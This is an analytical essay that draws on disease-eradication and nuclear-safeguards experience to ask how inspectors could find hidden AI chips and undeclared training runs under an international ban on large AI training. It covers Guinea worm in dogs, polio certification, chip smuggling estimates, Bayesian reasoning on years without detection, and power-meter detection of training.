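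The campaign had to give up on eradicating yellow fever because nobody could vaccinate the monkeys of the Amazon or kill every forest mosquito. Soper turned to eradicating *Aedes aegypti* from the Americas, which would at least stop the virus from spreading in towns. Many countries had got rid of the mosquito by the early 1960s, but it came back. A vaccine developed in the 1930s protects people, yet more than 2,000 Brazilians caught yellow fever between 2016 and 2018 in outbreaks that began in the forest. By the Dahlem definitions, a city can eliminate yellow fever, but nobody can eradicate it while monkeys carry the virus.

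### Guinea worm in dogs

The Guinea worm campaign initially assumed that the parasite depended on people. Someone drinks water containing tiny water fleas that carry the larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin, usually on a leg or foot. The patient puts the limb in water to relieve the burning, the worm releases new larvae, and water fleas eat them. On that assumption, the cycle should stop if villagers filtered their water and patients stayed out of ponds.

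Chad had reported no cases for about a decade when health workers found ten in 2010. In most countries, people who drank from the same pond had fallen ill together, but the cases that followed in Chad were scattered along the Chari river, often one to a village. In 2012 health workers found dogs in the same area with worms emerging from them, and genetic tests showed that the worms were the same species as those infecting people. National programmes have since reported the following numbers, with the animal figures before 2021 rounded.

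| Year | Human cases | Infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 542 | 27 |
| 2013 | 148 | 55 |
| 2014 | 126 | 115 |
| 2015 | 22 | 520 |
| 2016 | 25 | 1,050 |
| 2017 | 30 | 850 |
| 2018 | 28 | 1,100 |
| 2019 | 54 | 2,000 |
| 2020 | 27 | 1,600 |
| 2021 | 15 | 863 |
| 2022 | 13 | 685 |
| 2023 | 14 | 886 |
| 2024 | 15 | 664 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 10 | 683 |

Part of the rise in detected dog infections up to 2019 must be due to more searching, since hardly anyone was checking dogs in 2012. Nobody knows how many dogs were infected then, or how long dogs had been infected.

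Cameroon is the clearest example of a country that would appear free of Guinea worm if the programme counted only human cases. It reported none in 2024 or 2025, but the Carter Center reports 445 infected animals there in 2025, about two-thirds of the world total.

The leading explanation is that dogs catch the worm from food rather than drinking water. Fish and frogs swallow infected water fleas, and dogs eat frogs, small raw fish and discarded fish guts. Mark Eberhard of the CDC and his colleagues tested part of this by feeding infected water fleas to fish and tadpoles. A ferret that ate the tadpoles became infected, while one that ate the fish did not. Fish may still carry live larvae in their guts for a short time. If people also catch the worm from undercooked fish or frogs, that would explain why Chad's human cases did not cluster around ponds.

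The programme changed its methods accordingly. Health workers now ask owners to tie up infected dogs so they cannot reach water, teach villagers to bury fish guts, and treat ponds with a chemical that kills water fleas. People in affected countries can earn cash for reporting an infection. In 2025 national programmes investigated more than a million such reports, nearly all within 24 hours. The programme now also aims to end infections in animals, because WHO will not certify a country as free of Guinea worm while they continue. In Chad the number of infected animals fell from nearly 2,000 in 2019 to 147 in 2025.

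Discovering a reservoir does not have to end a campaign if the campaign can reach it. In Chad, owners can tie up their dogs, but Ethiopia's infected baboons are wild and have no owners to restrain them.

Polio has a small human reservoir. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened poliovirus, which most people excrete for only a few weeks. Some people with immune deficiencies cannot clear it and excrete it for years, during which it can regain the ability to paralyse. One British man excreted it for 28 years without being paralysed. Looking for paralysed children misses such people, so polio programmes also test the stools of patients with immune disorders.

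People discovered both animal reservoirs because some human cases did not fit the accepted theory. Yellow fever occurred where its mosquito was absent, and Guinea worm occurred in people who had not shared a pond. An AI inspectorate might get a similar clue. If someone is using a model that must have taken 10^26 FLOP to train, and every registered data centre can account for its work, then unregistered chips probably trained the model. But this clue would appear only after the training had succeeded.

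### Who owns the world's AI chips

A ban would start with a register of the chips that owners declared or inspectors found. Chips could remain off the register because someone hid them before the ban, smuggled them past export controls, kept them at a military site or held them in a state that had not joined the ban. We can estimate the number of unregistered chips by comparing the number sold with the number whose owners are known.

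Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company revenues and chip prices, then assigns the chips to owners using company statements and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to give a total of 20.2 million "chips", of which 15.7 million have a known owner, but these figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding its estimates for the cloud company CoreWeave (about 850,000) and the AI developer xAI (550,000) brings the sum to 15.7 million. The units are easy to confuse because about 20 million physical chips had also been sold by then.

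Of the 4.5 million left over, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Most of the "other" chips belong openly to dozens of smaller cloud companies, national computing projects in countries such as France and Canada, and firms such as Tesla. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would identify many of these owners and leave roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

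Even that estimate is fragile. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The mistake had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten thought possible.

Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, though it is not meant to include small sites. Amazon and Microsoft run classified data centres for the US government, so some chips with a well-known owner may be in buildings that no foreign inspector could enter. Other chips have not reached a data centre. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, which the ownership figures leave out. Chips in storage use no electricity and give off no heat, so monitoring power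 use or heat would not reveal them.

The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. According to *AI chips*, a November 2026 summary by Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of 20 million grew at that rate through 2026, it would now be around 50 million, and an untraced share of 5 per cent would have risen from 1 million to 2.5 million.

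Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the same shares apply to the stock at the end of 2025, the other 18 per cent would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Some of the countries holding those chips would probably join an agreement led by the United States and China. Chips in the rest would be known but beyond the agreement's reach, more like a disease reservoir in wild monkeys than a missed human case.

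Gaming graphics cards may be AI's nearest equivalent to the dogs of Chad. Epoch AI counts only specialised AI chips from five designers, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis. At MIRI's ratio of three to ten consumer machines per H100, matching 10,000 H100s would take 30,000 to 100,000 cards. Buying that many at once would attract attention, and the cards' small memory and slow connections make them hard to combine in one training run. Still, people already own millions of them, and no register of AI chips would list them.

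### What the hidden chips could train

One researcher at MIRI has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the register, while stressing that nobody knows. The table shows what stocks in that range could do if all the chips were used continuously for a single training run at half their peak speed. At that rate, one H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The bottom row uses an estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China.

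| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Time to match the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 23 days |
| 660,000 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 18 days |

Even the smallest of these stocks could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. The reservoir matters less if the limit is higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, that would prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP. A developer would need about 64,000 hidden H100-equivalents to exceed that limit within a year. The low end of the MIRI researcher's range would not be enough for even one such project, while the high end would be enough for seven.

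The table probably overstates what a real evader could do. It counts the hidden chips as one developer's property, but they might belong to hundreds of unconnected owners. Running 500,000 of them would also take about 500 megawatts. An owner would have to spread them over more than 50 sites to keep each one too small to spot easily in satellite images, and the links between sites would slow the training.

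Developers also use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs, a pattern that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found at OpenAI in 2024. The same page estimates that the five leading American developers each used between 615,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A covert project with 10,000 would therefore have less than 2 per cent of the computing power of the smallest of the five, though it could copy published methods.

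The assumption about arithmetic precision errs in the other direction. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a developer who trained at lower precision could do about twice as much computation with the same chips.

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions. This is the best available test of whether governments can keep track of chips, though the restrictions are unrelated to a worldwide ban.

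Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

The first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Half of that total comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Epoch AI discounts the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by an assumed detection rate. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, for example, the real volume is four times what they have detected.

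That detection rate, a case sensitivity, is nearly a guess. Epoch AI based its central value of 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The method gives a median of 530,000.

The second method starts from sellers in the Chinese market, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands. Multiplying the number of sellers by a plausible volume for each, and adding an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, gives a median of 700,000. The two results agree quite well, but both depend heavily on journalists' reporting, so both would miss an operation that no journalist could see.

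Other estimates are lower but overlap. Two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Their evidence included 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which together claimed stock implying about 100,000 H100s (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

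The most useful clues came from comparing two sets of records. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites listed only about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did. A mismatch in trade statistics also suggests diversion to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026, through routes including South-East Asian ports and university purchases.

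Comparing what was supplied with what is accounted for can reveal a reservoir that no search of buildings would find, because it shows that something is missing before anyone knows where it went. BC Hydro did this by comparing the power it supplied with the power it billed.

The buyers of smuggled chips are hiding them from the US government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government. If China joined an agreement and wanted to enforce it, its officials could question sellers who now advertise openly, and might then add many chips to the register. If the Chinese government instead wanted to keep a secret reserve, it would have hundreds of thousands of chips that no American seller had recorded as going to China.

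### Asking a chip where it is

A government could require chips to report their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which servers around the world send a message to the chip and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key so another machine cannot answer in its place. But if someone extracts the key, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip that is really in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering.

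The law has concentrated on exports. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on advanced chips before they leave the country. This rule would do little about chips smugglers had already delivered. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that shows customers where their chips are, but installation is optional, and a smuggler would not install it.

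Location checks also cannot find a chip that someone has switched off or disconnected. They would work best on registered chips, because an inspector could visit the last known address of any chip that stopped responding. For older chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections in which inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and make sure that no one removes any. Both methods keep known chips from joining the reservoir but do not find chips already in it.

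### Do hidden chips wear out?

Unlike monkeys and dogs, chips do not reproduce, which helps the monitors. Supporters of MIRI's draft therefore expect the stock of hidden chips to shrink as they break. How quickly it would shrink depends on the failure rate, for which there is little public evidence.

One of the best records of chip failures is in Meta's report on its Llama 3 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of the chips a year. The rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because technicians can repair or restart some faulty chips. But these chips were fairly new, and failures may become more common with age.

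If 9 per cent of the hidden chips failed each year, half would still work after seven years. A stock of 10,000 would take 39 years to fall below 260, the number that can complete MIRI's smallest prohibited run in three months. A stock of 500,000 would take 80 years. These figures assume a constant failure rate, and they would be much too long if most chips failed at around 15 years. But an owner could slow the decline by leaving chips in storage or repairing them with parts from broken ones. Wear would hardly matter to someone who started training at once, since only about 2 per cent of the chips would fail during a three-month run.

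The shorter lifetimes quoted for AI chips often describe when developers replace them rather than when they fail. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of the training of the most advanced models 3.9 years after its release. Developers replace it because newer chips do more work for each dollar and watt. A covert developer who could not buy newer chips would keep the old ones. Legal owners keep them too. When Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's stock, it assumed that the company would retire none in 2026 because demand for older chips was so strong. Falling computation needs could also increase the usefulness of the surviving chips faster than breakdowns reduced their number.

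### Can anyone add to the hidden stock?

The reservoir shrinks only if more hidden chips fail each year than leak in. If a fraction w of the hidden chips fails each year and L new ones leak in, the stock moves towards L/w. Suppose that factories make 20 million H100-equivalents a year, about as many as the world had acquired by the end of 2025, and that one in a thousand leaks. With w at 9 per cent, the hidden stock would settle at about 220,000, so a reservoir of 500,000 would shrink and one of 10,000 would grow. To keep the reservoir below 10,000, monitors would have to hold the leak to fewer than 900 chips a year, or about one in every 22,000 made.

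That level of precision is at least conceivable because advanced chips depend on so few firms: TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make most of the fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Inspectors could count components at each stage and check that the manufacturer had destroyed the defective ones. If inspectors lost track, governments could stop production by closing a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today. If one became feasible, it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

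Having a single manufacturer has not guaranteed control over who gets AI chips. TSMC made more than two million processor dies, the silicon cores of AI chips, that ended up with the Chinese technology company Huawei, even though American rules barred TSMC from supplying it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used other companies to place the orders. TSMC knew how many dies it had made but did not know who the real customer was.

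In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the suspected leak came after Nvidia had sold the chips. Smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Current export rules do not require anyone to keep tracking a chip after its sale, but MIRI's draft would, so that figure is a poor forecast for a ban. It still shows how much tighter the tracking would have to become.

If China stays outside the agreement, its own chip production is the largest gap in the plan. Huawei's chips now come from a manufacturing chain that does not depend on TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. But Nvidia's chips made up about 13 million H100-equivalents of the stock at the end of 2025. If Nvidia sold only that much again in 2026, 4 per cent of it would be 520,000 H100-equivalents,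 slightly more than the largest hidden stock that the MIRI researcher thought likely. Inspectors inside Huawei's suppliers could track those chips as they would TSMC's, but only with the Chinese government's consent.

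## Certification of absence: when finding nothing counts as evidence

An inspectorate might keep a good register of chips, search for unregistered ones and find nothing for several years. Health agencies have had to decide how much weight to give this kind of result, since a country that declares a disease gone too early may stop vaccinating while it is still spreading. They rely on certification, a formal finding by an independent body that a disease is absent from a territory or from the world. Nobody can observe an absence directly, so certifiers ask how long people have searched without finding the disease, and how likely the search was to find it if it was there.

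### Smallpox and Guinea worm

WHO certified a country free of smallpox only after health workers had kept searching for at least two years without finding a case. An international commission of outside experts then reviewed the country's records and checked them in the field. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, fell ill in October 1977. In December 1979, a global commission signed its finding that the disease was gone.

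Smallpox was unlikely to go unnoticed for two years because it was so visible. As Lederberg notes in *Summary and Assessment*, every infected person had a characteristic rash. One patient typically infected the next within two or three weeks, so a virus that survived for two years would have passed through about 40 people in a row. If health workers had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing each case, independently of the others, they would have had a 1.5 per cent chance of missing all 40. Many survivors also had scars for life, so when investigators found no pockmarks on children born after the last known case, they had evidence that the disease had been absent in earlier years as well as on the day of their visit.

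To be certified free of Guinea worm, a country must report no cases for at least three consecutive years while searching nationwide. The worm takes about a year to emerge, so three years cover only about three generations of the parasite. A WHO team then visits, and an international commission advises WHO whether to certify. Chad went a decade without reporting a case until 2010, which shows that a long absence of reports is weak evidence that the disease is gone when few people are looking for it.

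Cameroon, now home to most of the animals known to be infected with Guinea worm, shows a different weakness. WHO certified the country free of the disease in 2007, when the programme looked for the worm only in people. Nobody knows whether Cameroonian dogs already carried the worm then or caught it later from across the border with Chad. Either way, the certificate was evidence only about infections in people.

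### How long must polio be silent?

National committees assemble the evidence that polio is gone, regional commissions judge it, and a global commission makes the final decision. For decades, certifiers could consider certifying a region after three years without wild virus if surveillance was good enough (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3*, 2014). The Americas were the first region to use this rule, which was based on experience with smallpox, with time added for infections that cause no paralysis. *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission* (Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, 2022) acknowledges that there was "little scientific basis" for choosing three years, although later modelling suggested that the figure was about right.

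The best-known of these models is by Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*. As vaccination reduces the number of infections, the gaps between paralysed patients grow, so long periods without one become normal before the virus is gone. Eichner and Dietz simulated poliovirus spreading at random through 200,000 people who mixed evenly, in a fairly poor country. For any length of time without a paralysed patient, they calculated the proportion of such periods that ended with the virus still circulating. This proportion, the probability of silent circulation, fell below 5 per cent about 2.9 years after the last paralysed patient.

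The result assumes, optimistically, that doctors report every case of paralysis and that no group lives apart from the rest. Dominika Kalkowska and her colleagues relaxed both assumptions in a series of later models. For real places such as northern India and Tajikistan, they found that six months to three years without a case gave 95 per cent confidence that the virus was gone, provided surveillance for paralysis was perfect. Imperfect surveillance required a longer wait.

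In *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019) modelled a hypothetical country of a million people, a tenth of whom belong to a poorly vaccinated group. Health workers detect 95 per cent of polio cases in the rest of the population. As long as the group mixes with its neighbours, infections spread to them, so surveillance within the group hardly matters. If the group is completely isolated and health workers detect only a tenth of its cases, it takes almost six years without a detected case to be 95 per cent confident that the virus has stopped circulating. If they detect none of the group's cases, the absence of reported cases gives no confidence, however long it lasts.

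A virus has to keep infecting new people to survive, and a small group soon runs out of people to infect. In these simulations, polio could not last more than five years in an isolated, unvaccinated population of 4,000 or fewer, and it took at least 20,000 people to give the virus an even chance of lasting that long. Certifiers can therefore worry less about very small hidden communities. AI inspectors can't make the same assumption about small hidden stockpiles of chips, which can sit unnoticed in a warehouse for years and remain usable.

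The rule was also the same for all three types of wild poliovirus, although they paralyse people at different rates. Type 2 paralyses about one infected person in 2,000, a tenth of the rate for type 1, so there would have to be about 6,000 infections, rather than 600, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one paralysed patient. But certifiers waited much longer than three years for type 2. The last natural case was in India in 1999, and the commission declared the type eradicated in 2015.

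In June 2022 the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication dropped its fixed requirement of three years without detecting wild poliovirus. Three modelling teams, working independently on Pakistan and Afghanistan, had suggested that a shorter period could be enough where surveillance was very good. The commission now requires a flexible period of at least two years. It also considers how well surveillance works, which groups it fails to reach, and the genetic evidence about the last chains of infection. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* attributes the change partly to the spread of sewage sampling, which was not yet routine when the Americas were certified.

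In November 2025 the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication thought it "highly unlikely" that transmission would stop by the end of 2026, and calculated that even if it did, it could not certify the world before 2029. The *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) also describes plans for the regions that already have certificates. They will have to show that they are free of wild virus and "would have detected" it if it had been circulating.

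That second requirement is evidence of the system's sensitivity. This mattered in Afghanistan from 12 October 2025, when a border closure stopped health workers from sending stool and sewage samples to the laboratory in Islamabad. Untested samples piled up, so the lack of positive results from Afghanistan during those weeks was not evidence of absence.

### Nigeria in 2016

Nigeria had gone 23 months without detecting wild polio, and was close to certification, when a case turned up in Borno in July 2016. WHO had taken the country off its list of places with continuous transmission in September 2015, and one more year without a case would have met the old rule. A statistical model using data up to March 2015 had given an 84 per cent probability that the virus was gone. It also predicted that if the virus was still there, surveillance would almost certainly find a case by the end of 2015.

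The virus was still there in 2015, although no case appeared that year. Laboratories first confirmed it in two paralysed children, and investigators eventually found it in four paralysed patients and four healthy people.

Genes helped show where the Borno poliovirus had come from. Poliovirus changes at a fairly steady rate, about 1 per cent a year in the stretch of genetic code that laboratories usually compare, so the number of differences between a new sample and its nearest known relative gives a rough measure of how long the virus has been spreading unsampled. If a traveller had recently brought the virus from Pakistan or Afghanistan, it should have closely resembled viruses found there. Instead, Nightingale and colleagues report, the Borno samples were only weakly linked to the local virus of 2013 and had little similarity to one another, which suggests that the virus had been spreading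 within the region throughout the period when none was detected.

Polio programmes now routinely look for such gaps. They call a virus an "orphan" if it differs so much from every known relative that surveillance must have missed a long stretch of its spread. Nearly a quarter of the vaccine-derived polioviruses detected in 2025 up to early October were orphans, with Nigeria and Chad reporting the most. A programme can use orphans to find blind spots even in districts that meet every official target.

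Nightingale and colleagues calculated in hindsight how confident the certifiers should have been that the virus was gone. They started from an even chance when the silence began and updated it month by month using their estimates of surveillance sensitivity. By July 2016 the probability had reached 85 per cent. It would have been 75 per cent with reports of paralysis alone and 65 per cent with sewage samples alone. For the next silence, which ended with official certification in August 2020, the same method gave 98 per cent.

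Two results are a weak test of the method, although Nightingale and colleagues regard them as validating it. An 85 per cent chance that polio was absent is compatible with either outcome in 2016. The calculated confidence also depends on how much infection the system must be able to detect. When Nightingale and colleagues relaxed the requirement from one infection per 100,000 children to one per 10,000, by the middle of 2015 the calculation gave high confidence that polio was absent, a year before the virus reappeared.

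### Updating on silence

The same reasoning applies to a search for hidden AI programmes. Let q be the probability, before the search begins, that a hidden programme exists, and let S be the system sensitivity for one year. If a programme exists, the chance of t silent years is (1 − S)^t. If none exists, silence is certain, provided that investigators clear up every false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a programme exists despite t silent years:

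q(1 − S)^t / [q(1 − S)^t + 1 − q]

The formula nearly reproduces the Nigerian result. With q at 50 per cent, a monthly sensitivity of 7 per cent (about 58 per cent a year) and 23 silent months, it gives a 16 per cent chance that the virus was still there. Nightingale and colleagues calculated 15 per cent.

The table starts from a 20 per cent probability that a hidden AI programme exists. In the last column, half of that probability is for kinds of programme the system cannot detect.

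| Silent years | S = 50% | S = 20% | S = 5% | S = 50%, half invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 16.7% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.6% | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 13.0% | 11.1% |

Three years without a detection reduce the probability that a hidden programme exists to 3.0 per cent if the system would catch half of all programmes each year, but only to 11.3 per cent if it would catch a fifth. Getting below 1 per cent takes about five years with the better system and more than 14 with the worse one. If an inspectorate would notice only one programme in twenty each year, even a decade without a detection would provide very little evidence of absence.

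In the last column the probability never falls below 11.1 per cent, however long the silence lasts, because the search gradually rules out visible programmes but leaves the suspicion of invisible ones unchanged. If a fraction h of the suspicion concerns programmes that the system cannot see, the lower limit is qh/(qh + 1 − q). Continuing the same search for longer, or more diligently, cannot reduce this limit. A new kind of search, such as the examination of dogs in Chad, can help. If inspectors found a way to see most of the invisible programmes, so that h fell from a half to a fifth, the limit would fall to 4.8 per cent.

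This calculation is optimistic, partly because it assumes that any hidden programme existed from the beginning, whereas someone could start one at any time. Nightingale and colleagues allowed for a small monthly chance that a traveller would bring polio back. Suppose similarly that a new hidden programme has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year. Even if every kind of programme were detectable, the probability that one exists would settle at about 2 per cent if S is 50 per cent and at about 8 per cent if S is 20 per cent. A certificate of absence would therefore need renewing for as long as anyone might have a reason to start a programme.

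The formula also treats each year as an independent chance to find the programme. That is reasonable for a virus that must keep spreading, but chips that are well hidden this year may be just as well hidden next year. A programme that has escaped three searches is more likely to be hard to find, so each further year without a detection adds less evidence of absence than the last.

The starting value q is a matter of judgement, and governments will not agree on it. After three years without a detection, at an annual sensitivity of 50 per cent, a government that set q at 5 per cent would be below 1 per cent, while one that set it at 50 per cent would still be at 11 per cent. An inspectorate cannot settle that difference, but it could publish its sensitivity and the number of years without a detection, and let each government do its own calculation.

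### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, has long dealt with a similar problem. It distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if the declared sites and material are as the state described them, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors can check correctness by weighing, sampling and sealing declared material, but to check completeness they have to look for undeclared sites and material.

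The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked that countries' declarations were correct until 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret programme alongside its declared one. The Additional Protocol, a stronger type of agreement introduced in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some with no declared nuclear material. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there and test the dust for uranium particles, which can reveal past enrichment.

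If a state has a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It does so when it has found no indication that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. For 2023 it drew this conclusion for 74 of the 136 states that had both agreements, and was still evaluating the rest. For a state without an Additional Protocol, the agency normally draws a conclusion only about the declared material.

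Even the broader conclusion rests on a finding of "no indication", so it is only as strong as the search behind it. At declared sites, though, the agency defines how large a loss its inspectors should detect and how quickly. The amount is a "significant quantity", roughly enough for someone to make a first bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The time limit is one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium. An AI inspectorate would need equivalents of both numbers, which are harder to choose because it is unclear what scale of training is dangerous.

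*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides AI verification in much the same way. Inspectors must check that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared training run could take place in a secret data centre, or in a known one whose owner says the chips are doing something else. Inspectors therefore have a completeness problem even inside a building they visit every week.

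### How inspectors could check a declared site

At a declared site, the operator would tell inspectors which models it had trained, with which code and data, and how much computation each had taken. Inspectors could check this by rerunning parts of the training. They would start from a saved copy of the model from partway through training, repeat a short stretch with the declared code and data, and see whether they got the same result. They would use a small separate cluster that both sides had examined and secured, so that the operator's secrets did not leak.

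A successful rerun shows that the declared work is real, but not that it was the only work. To check for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues propose estimating the site's total computation with sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, and comparing it with the total for the declared jobs. If the declared jobs add up to much less, the declaration left out some work.

The amount of computation a cheat could hide depends on the error in the estimate. A site with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed performs about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the bookkeeping is accurate to within 5 per cent, about 2 × 10^24 FLOP could go undetected, which is twice the limit in MIRI's draft. At a site with 100,000 chips, the error would have to be below 0.3 per cent to rule out a single run just over that limit. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants. At a plant that handles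 eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Baker and colleagues combine the sensors with five other sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think any one of the six could in principle verify compliance alone, so using several would provide a backup if one failed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but people will probably be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. The scheme is meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for months, not a run on 260 chips.

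A simpler check might be enough where an operator says a site only runs finished models for users (inference). Inspectors would then only need to know whether any large training was happening there. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power consumption drops by roughly 30 per cent during each pause. Inference has no such rhythm, because users' requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

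Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a site's power supply could detect the rhythm of a training run. That rhythm drifts as chips overheat or connections slow down, so a program that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations with an operator who made no effort to hide, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of innocent cases. Older methods did much worse once the rhythm drifted. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, and the inspectors would own it, so they would not have to trust the operator's equipment.

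A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for a meter that runs continuously. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also combined the evidence from a whole day. This stricter test produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. An operator who disguised the training could sometimes escape detection, but in small-scale experiments the most successful disguise nearly doubled the computation needed.

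These figures come from simulated data centres, and the authors designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real measurements. The method detects training only through a regular cycle, which other kinds of computing can also produce. If the rules allow the site to do some training, the meter cannot easily show whether a run is above the limit. Total energy use is only weak evidence of how much computation a cheating operator has done.

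Measurements closer to the chip are more informative. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power supply of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From five seconds of data, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models their program had not seen. But to collect such data from a whole site, inspectors would need to fit and protect a very large number of probes.

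The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models increasingly gain ability from extra computation while answering, and that the two may come to look more alike. A correct finding that a site did no training would then be less reassuring.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in data centres and analyse the records confidentially in a shared centre that all sides could check. They deliberately assume that training spread across many small sites will become almost as efficient as training in one place, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres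 too. This strengthens the case that inspections of declared sites could be informative, but inspectors would still need to know where the sites are.

### What inspectors could truthfully certify

The table sets out what inspectors could say if the checks at declared sites worked as their designers hope. It uses the evidence on how detection depends on a site's size.

| H100-equivalents in the project | At declared sites | At undeclared sites |
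|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A diverted run would leave a large gap in the accounts | No sign of one, and hiding one would be difficult |
| 10,000 | A run lasting months would leave a gap at all but the largest sites | Probably no undisguised site, but a disguised one is possible |
| 260 | A three-month run could fit within the margin of error | Silence in satellite images means little |
| 16 | The same | A cluster this small is legal and need not be registered |

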